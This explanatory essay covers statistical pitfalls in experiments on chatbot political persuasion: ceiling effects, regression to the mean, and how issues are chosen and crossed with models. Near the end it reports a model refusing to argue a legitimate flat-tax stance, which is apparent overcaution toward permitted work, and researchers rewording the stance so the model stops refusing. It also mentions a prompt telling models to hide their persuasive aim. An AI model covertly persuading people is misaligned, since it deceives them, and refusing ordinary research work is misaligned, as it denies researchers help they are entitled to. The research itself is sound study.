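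Even without that check, a ceiling on the attitude scale might hide a change in supporters' attitudes, but it could not explain why more of them signed. Many supporters evidently agreed with the cause but had not yet acted on it, so signing still had room to rise.

The signing result, however, may have a problem at the other end of the scale. Suppose that, without any persuasion, 2% of non-supporters and 30% of supporters would sign. Raising willingness to sign by 0.3 standard deviations in both groups would add 2 percentage points among non-supporters and 11 among supporters. The same increase in willingness can look concentrated among supporters because more of them were already close to signing. These rates are invented, but comparing percentage-point changes between groups with different starting rates always carries this risk.

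Having plenty of room to move on the opinion scale does not guarantee a large effect either. Velez and colleagues had their chatbot argue against each participant's existing view of basic income, so participants with the most extreme views had the most room to move. The open conversation moved them, if anything, less than people near the midpoint, although this result depended on how the researchers specified the analysis. People with extreme views may have held them firmly enough to offset the extra room.

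Coppock (2016) found that information moves people in its direction whatever their initial beliefs. This is compatible with the figures of 9.4 and 15.2 points because the changes in his 20 survey experiments were small. If true opinions average 75 with a standard deviation of 20, the limit at the top of the scale reduces the measured change by about 0.2 points for a 2-point shift but by almost 3 points for a 15-point shift. The ceiling can therefore matter a good deal in research on chatbots even if it would go unnoticed in research on short messages.

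### Anthropic's test with indisputable facts

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, 2024) used claims from 28 less polarized issues, such as rules for space exploration, in its main test. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favor, and rated their support again. The test measured persuasion as the second rating minus the first. The control condition relied on people at the top of the scale.

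Subtracting the first answer from the second would count any change as persuasion, even if it had another cause, such as response bias, inattention or random noise. To measure the effect of these other causes, Anthropic showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the fact that water freezes at 0°C at standard atmospheric pressure. The average change was close to zero, and the company concluded that this control had worked as expected.

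The result rules out widespread careless answering. Suppose everyone rates the fact at 7 the first time, and a tenth of them click at random the second time. The random answers average 4, so the group's average falls by 0.3 points. On an open question where the average is already 4, the same carelessness would leave the average unchanged. Random answers always pull an average near the end of a scale toward the middle. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* describes a related problem.

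That 2026 paper tested whether AI advice makes people's choices converge. On yes/no tasks, it found some evidence that the AI simply added noise, and it calls the ceiling problem in those tasks partly mechanical.

The control provides much less evidence about bias on open questions, because people are certain about the freezing point of water. In the Bayesian formula, their prior is so precise that no argument moves them noticeably, and they also know which number to give the second time. Someone wavering between 4 and 5 on whether to regulate AI companions has neither that certainty nor an obvious number to repeat.

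There was also no room for an upward bias to show. The arguments in the main test all supported their claims, so the worrying biases are those that raise the second rating. For instance, people might agree more with a statement just because they have seen it twice. Someone who already rates a fact at 7 cannot rate it any higher. They could move down by as much as six points, but only by accepting an argument they knew to be false.

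Anthropic acknowledges that some participants may have reported larger shifts to appear persuadable. The pressure to please the researchers would work differently on opinions and facts, because moving from 4 to 5 on an open question makes a person look reasonable, while changing their mind about the freezing point of water makes them look foolish. Near-zero change on facts is therefore weak evidence that participants felt no such pressure on the 28 issues.

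A better control group would rate the same open claims after reading something irrelevant. This would measure any drift between the two ratings on those claims. It would still not measure the pressure to look persuadable, because people who read about an unrelated subject have no argument to give in to.

### Choosing issues and stances that leave room

Researchers can avoid ceilings by picking stances with moderate support, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for the first ten of their 707 issues, but their results then cover a narrower range of issues. In the invented experiment, dropping hospital waiting times raised the typical effect from 8 to 11 points, and screening for moderate support would do the same. The 11-point figure is correct for the other two issues, which have moderate support, but too high for all three.

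Even when average support for an issue is moderate, some people may start too close to the top of the scale to register a full shift. If everybody starts at 50, a true shift of 10 points produces a measured change of 10. If half start at 5 and half at 95, the average is still 50, but those at 95 can rise by only 5 points, so the measured change is 7.5. Researchers who screen issues should look at the whole distribution of answers as well as the average.

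Another approach is to have the chatbot argue against each person's own view, so that everyone has room to move in the direction of the argument. Chen and colleagues did this in their second study, with 6,157 participants. They asked each person whether they agreed with a policy on either the minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants, and did not allow a neutral answer. People in the treatment group then talked to a chatbot that argued for the opposite side.

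This design measures how well AI persuades opponents, so its results are more comparable to the 15.2 points in the 707-issue study than to the 9.4. A campaign that sends everybody the same message would get a smaller average effect. Because participants must choose a side, the chatbot also sometimes argues against a view they barely hold. Velez and colleagues instead let participants answer neutrally and, for those who did, randomly chose which side the chatbot would argue.

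Comparing arguments for a policy with arguments against it also becomes difficult. All four AI models in the study by Chen and colleagues had larger effects when arguing for the policies (17 to 26 percentage points) than when arguing against them (8 to 12). But the models argued for the policies only with opponents and against them only with supporters, so the difference may come from the arguments or from the people. The researchers also suggest that it could be an artifact of the two issues. The open conversation about basic income gives that suggestion some support, because it moved supporters more than opponents.

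Assigning the stance at random, as Lin and colleagues did in their election experiments, makes the two directions of persuasion comparable but means many participants hear arguments for a side they already support.

### Why selected opponents drift back

Arguing against people's own views creates a further problem, regression to the mean. A person's first rating is partly their opinion and partly noise, such as a misread question or a passing mood. Some people who give a low rating do so partly because their noise was negative. Their noise will usually be different the second time, so the group's average rating rises even if nobody persuades them.

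Suppose true opinions average 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and each rating adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. The variance of the ratings is 20² + 10² = 500, of which true opinions account for 400, or 80%. People who first answer 20 are 30 points below the average, but on average only 80% of that distance reflects their true opinions. Their second rating will average 50 − 0.8 × 30 = 26, a rise of 6 points without any persuasion.

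People who first answered below 50 give an average rating of about 32 the first time and 36 the second. The average for those who first answered above 50 falls by the same amount. If a chatbot argues against each person's view, both averages move in the direction it argues for, so a chatbot with no effect appears to persuade people by 3.6 points.

A control group removes the error if researchers select and score it in the same way as the treatment group. They record everyone's first rating, note which side the chatbot would argue to each person, and only then randomly assign people to groups. Control participants drift by 3.6 points towards the side the chatbot would have taken. If the true persuasive effect is 10 points, the treatment group moves by 13.6, and subtracting the control group's 3.6 leaves 10. Velez and colleagues scored their control group in this way. Comparing selected opponents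 with an unselected control group would not remove the error, because the drift in an unselected group averages out to zero.

Regression to the mean also inflates conversion rates. Among people who initially opposed the stance, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of human persuaders. In the invented example, noise alone would move about a fifth of the people who first answered below 50 to above 50 the second time. So 48% overstates the share of opponents whom AI converted. The 16.5-point lead over the human persuaders is more reliable, because regression to the mean should affect both groups equally.

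The same problem affects Anthropic's breakdown of change by initial support. People who first answered 1 could only keep that answer or raise it, and some of the increase would have happened without an argument. The control condition used different statements, so it can't show how much.

### Better scales and statistical corrections

More answer options help when a scale is too coarse to register small changes in opinion. On a five-point scale, someone may become noticeably more favorable and still choose "agree". But with extra options between the two ends, someone already at the top of the scale still can't give a higher answer.

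Velez and Liu (2024) encountered this problem in *Confronting Core Issues*, which asked people about political issues they cared deeply about and then showed them AI-written arguments. Across five experiments, 68% to 89% of participants chose the top answer on a seven-point scale of attitude strength. Even on a 0–100 scale of certainty, 50% to 70% answered exactly 100.

Those scales could show opinions weakening but had little room to show them hardening, which the researchers also wanted to detect. They therefore wrote questions on which fewer people would choose the most extreme answer. One set asked how confidently people would defend their position in situations such as a live interview. Another asked what they would sacrifice for it, including whether they would end a friendship or go to jail. In the last two experiments, only about 13% of the control group reached the top of the confidence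 scale, and fewer than 1% reached the top of the sacrifice scale.

Harder questions, such as whether someone would go to jail for a policy, leave more room to measure change in extreme opinions. That room mattered because the research examined how counterarguments affect deeply held views. According to *The Fairest Test*, a first-person account of the research, mild counterarguments weakened these views while vitriolic ones hardened them. But being willing to go to jail for a policy is different from agreeing with it, so these questions partly change what the experiment measures.

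Asking several questions about the same policy keeps the measure closer to agreement. Velez and colleagues' index combined questions about basic income in general, a payment of $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. Someone who fully accepts the guarantee may still have doubts about the $1,500. Averaging several answers also reduces noise, and therefore regression to the mean, but the extra questions make the survey longer.

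A researcher can also divide the persuasive effect by the largest possible effect. On hospital waiting times, the control group ended 8 points below the top of the scale, so a gain of 2 points is 25% of the possible change. The gain was 14 of 49 possible points (29%) for food irradiation and 8 of 45 (18%) for the minimum wage. By this measure, hospital waiting times rank above the minimum wage instead of far below it.

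Dividing by a small number magnifies errors, though. A one-point error changes the hospital figure by 12.5 percentage points and the food irradiation figure by only 2. The measure is even more erratic for individuals. Someone who goes from 99 to 100 has made all of the possible change, and someone who starts at 100 has no score. The measure is also suitable only if the arguments support the very top of the scale. If they support 95, a person who starts at 95 has no reason to move, yet the last 5 points still count as a failure to persuade.

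Researchers can use censored models to try to estimate opinion change past the end of the scale. The best-known, the tobit model, treats an answer below 100 as the person's opinion and an answer of 100 as "100 or more". The researcher assumes a shape for the distribution of underlying opinions, usually a normal curve, and finds the average and standard deviation that make the observed answers most likely.

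In the earlier example, the information comes from the share of people who answered 100. Before the conversation, the true average was 85 and 22.7% answered 100, which places the top of the scale 0.75 standard deviations above the average. Afterward, 40.1% answered 100, which places it 0.25 standard deviations above. The true average therefore rose by half a standard deviation, or 10 points, although the average rating rose by only 6.9.

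Ordinal models apply similar reasoning to scales with a few ordered answers. They assume that each person has a continuous underlying opinion and that their answer changes when this opinion crosses a threshold. The thresholds are estimated from the data, so the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" can be larger than the step from "neutral" to "agree", whereas a plain average treats the steps as equal. The results are in units of the underlying opinion, which are harder to explain than points on the original scale.

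Both kinds of model depend on assumptions about a part of the distribution that nobody can observe. If the true distribution is lopsided, or if the conversation changes its spread, the estimated effect can be wrong even with a very large sample. Both also assume that people who answer 100 could agree even more strongly. If those people already agree completely, the correct effect in the example is 6.9 points, and the model's estimate is 3.1 points too high.

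## How few issues mix up the message with the subject

Even a perfect response scale can't show whether a text changed minds because of its style or its subject. In an invented example, a team wants to know whether stories persuade people better than statistics. It writes a story in favor of selling irradiated food and a page of statistics against a higher minimum wage, and gives each text to 500 people. Compared with a control group for each issue, the story moves opinion by 12 points and the statistics by 7.

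Several things other than storytelling, the team's preferred explanation, could have caused the 5-point gap. People may change their minds more easily about food irradiation than about the minimum wage. Arguing for a policy may be easier than arguing against one. The evidence for irradiated food may be stronger than the evidence against a higher minimum wage, in which case any competent writer would have been more persuasive arguing for it. Or the story may be unusually good, or the statistics unusually dull.

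Style and issue are confounded here, meaning that these two possible causes always change together. Randomly assigning people to texts doesn't separate their effects, and adding more readers wouldn't either. Control groups don't help because they correct for people's starting opinions, but not for how easily those opinions change.

The team can fix this by having the story and the statistical text both argue for selling irradiated food, so that neither the issue nor the side can explain the gap between them. The available evidence still can, since there may be a gripping case of food poisoning to retell but few good statistics. If the team writes ten stories and ten statistical texts for the same stance, one unusually persuasive text no longer decides the result. The team then learns a good deal about how stories and statistics compare, but only on food irradiation.

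### Jackson and Jacobs on experiments with one message

Communication researchers took up this problem decades before chatbots. The standard reference is *Generalizing about Messages* (Jackson and Jacobs, 1983). According to *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"* (Brashers and Jackson, 1999), the article called for testing several messages as examples of each treatment and counting the differences between those messages as a source of random variation in the estimated effect.

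In a single-message design, one text represents a whole category of messages. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* gives the example of gain-framed appeals, which describe the benefits of doing something, and loss-framed appeals, which describe the disadvantages of not doing it. An experiment comparing the two typically uses one text of each kind. The paper likens this to studying whether men are taller than women by measuring one man and one woman, which nobody would do, however careful the measurements.

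Some researchers defended single-message experiments by arguing that a later meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, could generalize from them. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* compares this strategy with multiple-message experiments and finds the latter more dependable, efficient and practical. *The Messages Replication Factor* (1994) describes a statistical controversy over whether to treat the messages as fixed, which limits the conclusion to the texts tested, or as random draws from a larger population of texts.

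The variation between messages was large. *Message Design Choices* reports prediction intervals, the ranges in which a new study's effect would probably fall, and many of them include both positive and negative effects. A second team that repeats an experiment with a new pair of texts could therefore easily get the opposite result, even if neither team made an error.

Chatbots solve part of the problem by writing a new text for every participant. If 500 people discuss food irradiation with a chatbot, no single unusually persuasive message can decide the result. The result could still be specific to food irradiation, though, so in experiments on AI conversations, having few issues is usually a bigger concern than having few texts.

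### Nested and crossed designs

Researchers comparing two chatbots can use a nested design, in which each chatbot argues on its own set of issues, or a crossed design, in which both argue on every issue.

Suppose chatbot A moves opinion by 14 points on food irradiation and 8 on the minimum wage, while chatbot B moves it by 11 and 5. A is 3 points more persuasive on both issues. If a nested experiment tested A only on the minimum wage and B only on food irradiation, it would measure 8 points for A and 11 for B, and would wrongly rank B higher. A crossed experiment would measure A's 3-point lead because it tests both chatbots on both issues.

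This works neatly because A's lead is the same on both issues. Often the difference between two chatbots depends on the issue, which statisticians call an interaction. The next table, also with invented effects, compares a chatbot that relies on statistics with one that tells stories.

| | Food irradiation | Minimum wage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics chatbot | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| Story chatbot | 9 | 11 | 10 |
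| Lead of the statistics chatbot | +5 | −3 | +1 |

Statistics might work well on food irradiation because few people have heard them, and badly on the minimum wage because most people have. A team that tested both chatbots only on food irradiation would conclude that the statistics chatbot was more persuasive, and a team that tested them only on the minimum wage would conclude the opposite, though each would be right about the issue it tested.

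The crossed experiment shows that the ranking changes with the issue, but its average is less informative than it looks. If the team adds a third issue on which the story chatbot leads by 3 points, the statistics chatbot goes from leading by 1 point on average to trailing by 0.3.

A formula shows what crossing removes. Write the effect of chatbot i on issue j as

effect = m + a_i + b_j + c_ij,

where m is the overall average, a_i is how much better or worse chatbot i is in general, b_j is how easily people change their minds on issue j, and c_ij is the extra amount that chatbot i gains or loses on that particular issue. If chatbot 1 argues only on issue 1 and chatbot 2 only on issue 2, the measured difference between them is

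(a_1 − a_2) + (b_1 − b_2) + (c_11 − c_22).

In a crossed design it is

(a_1 − a_2) + the average of (c_1j − c_2j) over the issues tested.

The b terms cancel, so it no longer matters that some issues are easier than others. The interaction terms remain, and only testing more issues averages them out. A nested design with hundreds of randomly allocated issues would also give a fair comparison, but a noisier one, because the b terms would have to average out too.

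Interactions don't always reverse rankings. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, for instance, AI's lead over human persuaders varied by issue, but AI never fell behind.

### Two issues and two sides

The paper by Chen and colleagues (March 2026) is a good example because its design is crossed for one question and confounded for another. Its two experiments had 19,145 participants in total, and it measures effects mainly as the percentage of people who ended up on the AI's side.

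In August 2025, the researchers in Study 1 randomly assigned 12,988 participants to one of the two issues and, in the AI groups, to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4. Each model argued on both issues, so the comparison between the four models is fair. But every model argued for the tuition policy and against the wage increase, so the gap between 20.3 percentage points on tuition and 13.6 on the minimum wage could come from the issue or from the side the models argued.

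The size of the gap also depends on the measure. On the original five-point scale, the effects were 0.57 and 0.52 points, a relative difference of about a tenth, while the percentage-point figures differ by half. The likely reason is the yes/no cutoff. Average support before the conversation was about 4.2 out of 5 for the higher minimum wage and 2.8 for the tuition policy, so more people were probably close to the cutoff on tuition.

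In Study 2 (November 2025), each model argued against the participant's prior view, so the side it took varied. The table gives the effects in percentage points.

| Model | Tuition, arguing for | Tuition, arguing against | Minimum wage, arguing for | Minimum wage, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.4 | 7.1 | 20.1 | 16.2 |
| GPT-5 | 22.5 | 9.1 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 25.2 | 5.2 | 15.2 | 13.4 |
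| Grok 4 | 19.1 | 4.9 | 13.3 | 10.2 |
| Average of the four | 25 | 7 | 17 | 13 |

When the models argued for the policy, they persuaded people more on tuition (25 points) than on the minimum wage (17). When they argued against it, they persuaded people more on the minimum wage (13 points) than on tuition (7). Study 1 had compared arguments for the tuition policy with arguments against the minimum wage policy, a pairing that produced effects of 25 and 13 points in Study 2. If the researchers had chosen the opposite side on each issue, they would have compared 7 with 17 and probably concluded that people are easier to persuade on the minimum wage.

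Study 2 does not fully separate the effect of the issue from the effect of the side argued either, because different people heard each side. The estimates for arguing in favor of the minimum wage increase are also imprecise (95% intervals of about ±7 points) because few participants initially opposed it.

### How stable the rankings were

Chen and colleagues report a stable order, with Claude the most persuasive, GPT and Gemini in the middle, and Grok the least persuasive. Grok's position is better supported. In Study 2 it came last in all four combinations of issue and side, on both the percentage measure and the five-point scale. If the four models were equally persuasive, there would be a 1 in 64 chance of the same model finishing last all four times. In Study 1 Grok came last on tuition, barely behind GPT-4.1, but on the minimum wage GPT-4.1 did worse on the percentage measure (11.7 points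 against Grok's 12.7).

Claude's lead is less consistent. Claude Sonnet 4 came first on both issues in Study 1, with 22.4 points on tuition and 15.9 on the minimum wage. In Study 2, measured in percentage points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in three of the four combinations, and GPT-5 beat it when arguing against the tuition policy. On the five-point scale, Claude led in only two and came third when arguing for a higher minimum wage. Some of these changes in rank are probably noise, since GPT-5's lead over Claude on the tuition policy was 2 percentage points and each estimate has a margin of error of more than 4.

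Chen and colleagues infer from the similar rankings on the two issues that a model's persuasive ability generalizes across issues, but two issues are weak evidence for that. If Claude were the most persuasive model on only 70% of all political issues, it would still rank first on both of two randomly picked issues with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. So a team that finds the same winner on both issues can't rule out that another model wins on nearly a third of the rest. We can reasonably expect Claude to do well on a third issue, but we can't tell much from the data about how often it would lose.

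The experiments also compared AI with human campaigning, but the message was mixed up with the format as well as the issue. On tuition, a campaign video moved 13.5% of people to the AI's side, compared with 20.3% for the chatbots. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers used an adjusted result from an earlier experiment, which was 5.9 points compared with 13.6 for AI. The tuition video lasted 43 seconds, while a conversation could last more than eight minutes and respond to objections, so the comparison is between two formats as much as between AI and humans.

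### The information prompt on hundreds of issues and on two

One disagreement between studies shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether an issue caused a result. In the 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave AI models one of eight prompts. The most persuasive was an information prompt, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. It was 2.29 points more persuasive (95% interval 1.84 to 2.75) than a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Issues and prompts were assigned independently and at random, so each prompt was used on roughly the same mix of issues, and easier issues can't explain the gain.

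Chen and colleagues copied the information prompt word for word and found no overall gain over their plain prompt. In Study 1, the information prompt did slightly worse than the plain one on tuition (19.6 points against 21.0) and slightly better on the minimum wage (13.9 against 13.3). The direction was the same in Study 2, with 15.8 against 18.4 on tuition and 14.0 against 13.7 on the minimum wage.

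The studies differ in much more than their issues, so they don't establish that facts work on issues in general but not on immigration and the minimum wage. That difference is plausible, since the prompt calls for information people are unlikely to know, and Americans have heard a great deal about both issues.

| | Hackenburg and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | 707 | 2 |
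| Country | United Kingdom | United States |
| Models | 19, up to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 | 7 others, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Comparison prompt | Be as persuasive as possible | Persuade, stay on topic, keep replies concise |
| Main outcome | Three ratings from 0 to 100 | Share of people on the AI's side |

The outcome measure explains some of the disagreement. On the five-point scale, the information prompt did slightly better on both issues in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments, by 0.003 to 0.062 points. One step on that scale corresponds to 25 points on a 0–100 scale, where the average gain is about 0.9 points, with a margin of error of a little over one point. That is smaller than 2.29 but no longer seems to contradict it.

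The models probably matter more. The information prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also did worse with the prompt on both issues in Study 1, and GPT-5 did worse in all four combinations of issue and side in Study 2. In an average over all models, these gains and losses partly cancel out.

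This can't be a general feature of OpenAI's models, because in the 707-issue study the prompt helped GPT-4.5 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o more than it helped an older GPT-4o. The reason may be that the prompt displaced other tactics. Chen and colleagues had an AI model rate the conversations, and with the information prompt GPT-5 asked participants fewer questions about themselves and less often urged them to act. Calls to action were associated with larger opinion changes, but named sources and numbers were not. These are only correlations, and the opinion changes could have prompted the calls to action. In one conversation, the chatbot told a participant to contact their representatives just after noting that the two of them agreed.

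Even within one issue and one model, comparing the plain prompt with the information prompt also mixes the effects of several instructions. Only the plain prompt included an instruction to reply concisely, and only the information prompt included an instruction to hide the aim of persuading.

The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues used eight UK causes and five models in the first experiment. Three of those models (GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4) also appeared in Chen and colleagues' Study 1. The information prompt raised support for the petitions by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts, so a gain is possible with newer models, at least on average. But the other prompts came from a pool of 200 randomly generated ones, which may have been weaker than a plain request to persuade. The information prompt also did not raise petition signing more than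 the others (12 percentage points against 13), so here too the result depended on which outcome was measured.

A study with only two issues could also miss the gain by chance. The gain on individual issues presumably varies around the 2.29-point average. If the standard deviation were 3 points (an invented figure), two randomly chosen issues would show an average gain of zero or less about 14% of the time, even with unlimited participants.

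To find out whether the issues are responsible, researchers would have to change only the issues. They could run Chen and colleagues' models, prompts and questions on American participants with, say, 50 more issues. If the information prompt helped on most of those but still not on tuition and the minimum wage, the issues would be the cause.

### 24 models on the same ten issues

A larger crossed design already exists for written messages. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tested whether larger models are more persuasive. They had each of 24 models write three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy stances, for a total of 720 messages. The study appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*.

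Each of the 25,982 participants was assigned one issue. Most read a single AI message, some read a human one, and a control group read nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points on a 0–100 scale. Doubling a model's size added about 0.9 points, so each further point needed a much larger model. The advantage of larger models shrank towards zero once the researchers adjusted for whether a message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. This suggests that many small models were less persuasive because they failed at these basics.

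The analysis also estimated how much effects varied for different reasons. The standard deviation was 3.4 points between messages, 2.3 between issues and only 1.0 between models of the same size. With these numbers one can work out what a smaller study would have found. If two equally good models had each written one message on a different issue, the difference between their effects would have had a standard deviation of

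√2 × √(3.42² + 2.32²) ≈ 5.8 points

from the choice of messages and issues alone. Putting both messages on the same issue removes the 2.32 and brings this down to 4.8. With 30 messages per model, spread over the same ten issues, it falls to √2 × 3.42 / √30, or about 0.9. Real differences between models of the same size would disappear in the first two designs and have a chance of showing up in the third.

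Because the design was crossed, the researchers could also see that model size mattered more on some issues than others. Effects were small on affirmative action and larger models gained little there, while on veterans' healthcare both the effects and the gains from size were much bigger. Doubling a model's size added 0.9 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 across issues. If these gains follow a normal distribution, larger models would do worse on roughly one issue in fourteen, so the interaction between size and issue would rarely reverse the ranking.

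This only partly solves the problem. The analysis let the advantage of size vary by issue but had no term for a particular model doing well on a particular issue, so it can't show how often two models of similar size would change order from one issue to another. It counts any such effect as variation between messages, which would make the figure of 0.9 points for 30 messages somewhat too low. The models are from 2024 or earlier, and their ranking on short messages may differ from their ranking in conversations.

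Issue and side also remain confounded, because all 24 models argued the same side of each issue. They argued for more privatization of veterans' healthcare and for ending affirmative action. Nobody knows whether the difference in persuasiveness between these issues would remain if the models had argued the opposite sides. Covering both sides would have taken 1,440 messages and cut the average number of readers per message from about 27 to 14. But each model would have kept the same total number of readers, so the comparison between models would have lost almost no precision.

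## How researchers choose their issues

A crossed design compares chatbots fairly on the issues it includes, but researchers still have to choose those issues. They usually document how they recruited participants, including quotas for age and sex, but say much less about how they chose what to show them. In *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, the behavioral scientists Uri Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis describe stimulus selection in psychology experiments as typically unsystematic, undocumented and irreproducible.

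An issue list is easier to judge when treated as a sample of the population the researchers have in mind, such as the policies that British voters argue about. The researchers take candidate issues from a source, such as a polling company's website, filter some out, and word each remaining issue as a stance.

A filter changes the typical effect by an amount that depends on how many issues it removes and how unusual those issues are:

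change in average = share removed × (average effect of the issues kept − average effect of the issues removed).

In the invented experiment, dropping hospital waiting times removed a third of the issues and raised the average by 1/3 × (11 − 2) = 3 points. A filter that removes half the candidate issues doesn't distort the average if the removed issues resemble the ones it keeps. Researchers seldom know whether the removed issues are similar, because they don't run experiments on them.

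### Issues on which opinions should move easily

Anthropic's 2024 test is now mostly of historical interest, since its strongest model was Claude 3 Opus, but the company explained its choice of issues clearly. Two earlier studies of AI-written arguments had used six controversial issues, such as smoking bans and assault weapons, and six statements from propaganda. Anthropic instead chose 28 complex and emerging issues, including online content moderation and the proper use of AI-generated content. It expected people's opinions on these to be easier to change because the public had debated them less.

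For each issue, the company wrote one supporting and one opposing claim, 56 in total. This protects the average against some of the problems of arguing only one side, because when people already agree strongly with one claim, their agreement with the opposing claim still has plenty of room to rise.

Filtering for malleable opinions limits the test of AI-written arguments to issues on which few people have made up their minds. This makes sense for ranking models, because two models that both fail to move anybody can't be ranked. It is a weaker basis for the finding that Claude 3 Opus was about as persuasive as human writers, because Claude and human writers might be equally persuasive on content moderation but differ on abortion.

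Anthropic also assumed that opinions on its issues were malleable and reported no comparison with polarized issues. Salvi and colleagues had people rate candidate issues, then sorted the issues by opinion strength. Anthropic did not name a larger list from which it took its 28 issues, so another team could not draw a second set in the same way. It did publish all the claims, so readers can judge them for themselves.

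### Building a list of 707 issues

For the first part of their 707-issue study, Hackenburg and colleagues picked ten stances from YouGov polls. They looked for moderate public support, a range of policy areas and political balance. Four of the stances lean towards the Labour Party, four towards the Conservatives, and two are neutral.

The wording is not balanced. All four Labour-leaning stances mention a drawback. One is that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing become more expensive. None of the Conservative-leaning stances mentions a drawback, and the one on immigration includes a supporting argument, that lower immigration would help public services meet demand. Mentioning a drawback probably lowers baseline agreement, which may have been the purpose, but it also gives participants an objection that the chatbot has to answer. If the chatbots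 had moved people further on one party's stances than on the other's, the wording could have been the reason.

For the rest of the study, the researchers built a much larger list from two sources.

| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Topics collected from YouGov's website | 611 |
| Topics left after GPT-4o removed unsuitable ones | 384 |
| Stances that GPT-4o wrote for 15 policy areas | 360 |
| Both sources together | 744 |
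| Stances left after the researchers' own review | 697 |
| Total with the first ten | 707 |

Hackenburg and colleagues told GPT-4o to discard YouGov topics that were irrelevant to current British politics, would mean little outside Britain, or named individual people. This removed 37% of the topics. Without topics about individuals, the list is of little use for studying elections, in which voters choose between people. Leaving out purely British topics makes the results easier to compare with American ones, but all the participants were British, and a campaign in Britain might well concern such a topic.

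The final review removed only 6% of the stances, mostly because they were unclear, awkwardly phrased or irrelevant. If the issues discarded in both steps would have had effects 3 points smaller than the ones kept, the first filter would have raised the average effect of the YouGov topics by 1.1 points, and the review would have raised the average of the whole list by only 0.2 points.

The researchers chose the 15 policy areas themselves. GPT-4o divided each area into six sub-topics and wrote two liberal and two conservative stances for each. Every area therefore supplied 24 stances, so energy and utilities counts as much as immigration, and water infrastructure counts as much as the asylum system. Equal numbers give good coverage but don't reflect how much voters care about each area or how often campaigns argue about it.

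GPT-4o was also a persuader in the experiments. It may have tended to write stances it could easily argue for, which would make AI look more persuasive than it would on issues that people wrote. This is speculation, but one could check it in the data by comparing the average effect on the YouGov half of the list with the average on the GPT-4o half.

The researchers randomly assigned issues to participants, but they kept all 697 stances that passed their filters rather than drawing them at random from a longer list. Their average effect of 9.4 points is therefore a good measurement for this list, but how well it applies to British political issues in general depends on how well the two sources and the filters cover those issues.

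### Picking the issues with the largest earlier effects

A long list of issues with measured effects lets later researchers choose issues by how much people's opinions changed. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) did this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, an experiment with 1,500 UK adults that tested whether telling people about a chatbot makes it less persuasive. Some participants saw a label saying they were talking to an AI, some also learned that its instructions were to change their opinion, and a control group learned neither. The researchers could detect a reduction in persuasion only if the chatbot was persuasive without the labels, so they looked for issues on which Hackenburg and colleagues had found strong effects.

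They started from 688 of the earlier stances and chose four from each of the 15 policy areas. In each area they took the highest-ranked Labour-leaning stance and the highest-ranked Conservative-leaning stance, then the two highest-ranked stances that remained. The ranking included small penalties for extreme baseline agreement and for wording nearly identical to another stance. The 60 chosen stances had adjusted effects between 10.1 and 21.3 points in the earlier study. Because of the quotas, 21 of them ranked outside the overall top 60, and the lowest ranked 235th.

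These earlier figures overstate the persuasion that a new experiment would measure on the same issues, because some issues ranked high partly due to positive noise in their estimates. This is regression to the mean, which affects selected opponents in the same way.

If the true effects and the noise both follow normal distributions, the true effect to expect for an issue with a given estimate is

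δ̄ + [σ_ψ² / (σ_ψ² + s²)] × (estimate − δ̄),

where δ̄ is the typical effect, σ_ψ is the between-issue spread and s is the standard error of the estimate for that issue. Suppose the typical effect is 10 points, the spread is 3 and the standard error is 4. The estimates then have a standard deviation of 5, and the highest 60 out of 688 will average about 19 points. The fraction in brackets is 9/25, so the true effects on those 60 issues will average only about 13. A researcher who planned a study around 19 points would expect far too much.

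Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that opinions in the control group shifted by 12.6 points, in the lower part of the range from 10.1 to 21.3. This could mean that earlier estimates were inflated, but differences between the studies could also have raised or lowered the figure. The new experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign, and gave it at most six turns instead of ten. The 12.6 points are also a simple before-and-after change, because everybody in the experiment, including the control group, talked to a persuasive chatbot.

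The 12.6-point figure is a fair estimate for the 60 issues because it comes from new participants, so noise in the old data doesn't inflate it. But it is probably too high for the full list of 688, because choosing issues by noisy estimates still favors those on which people truly move further than average. In the invented example, the true average is 13 points for the 60 issues and 10 for the whole list.

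The choice of issues matters less for the comparison the researchers cared about. The AI label made practically no difference, while revealing the chatbot's instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points, and both results held in the more and the less persuadable half of the 60 issues. But revealing the instructions could hardly prevent 6 points of persuasion on an issue where the chatbot moves people by only 3.

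The chatbot's refusals also limited which stances the researchers could use. In trial runs, GPT-5.6 Terra refused half the time to argue for a flat tax rate "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". The researchers changed the ending to say that some lower-income people may pay more tax, and the model complied in all ten new trials. The new version is a little easier to agree with. Dropping refused stances would have been worse, because the list would then cover only what a model will argue for. But the stances that models refuse will change as the models change, so two studies that start from the same list may end up with different wordings.

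### One issue that comes up in ordinary conversation

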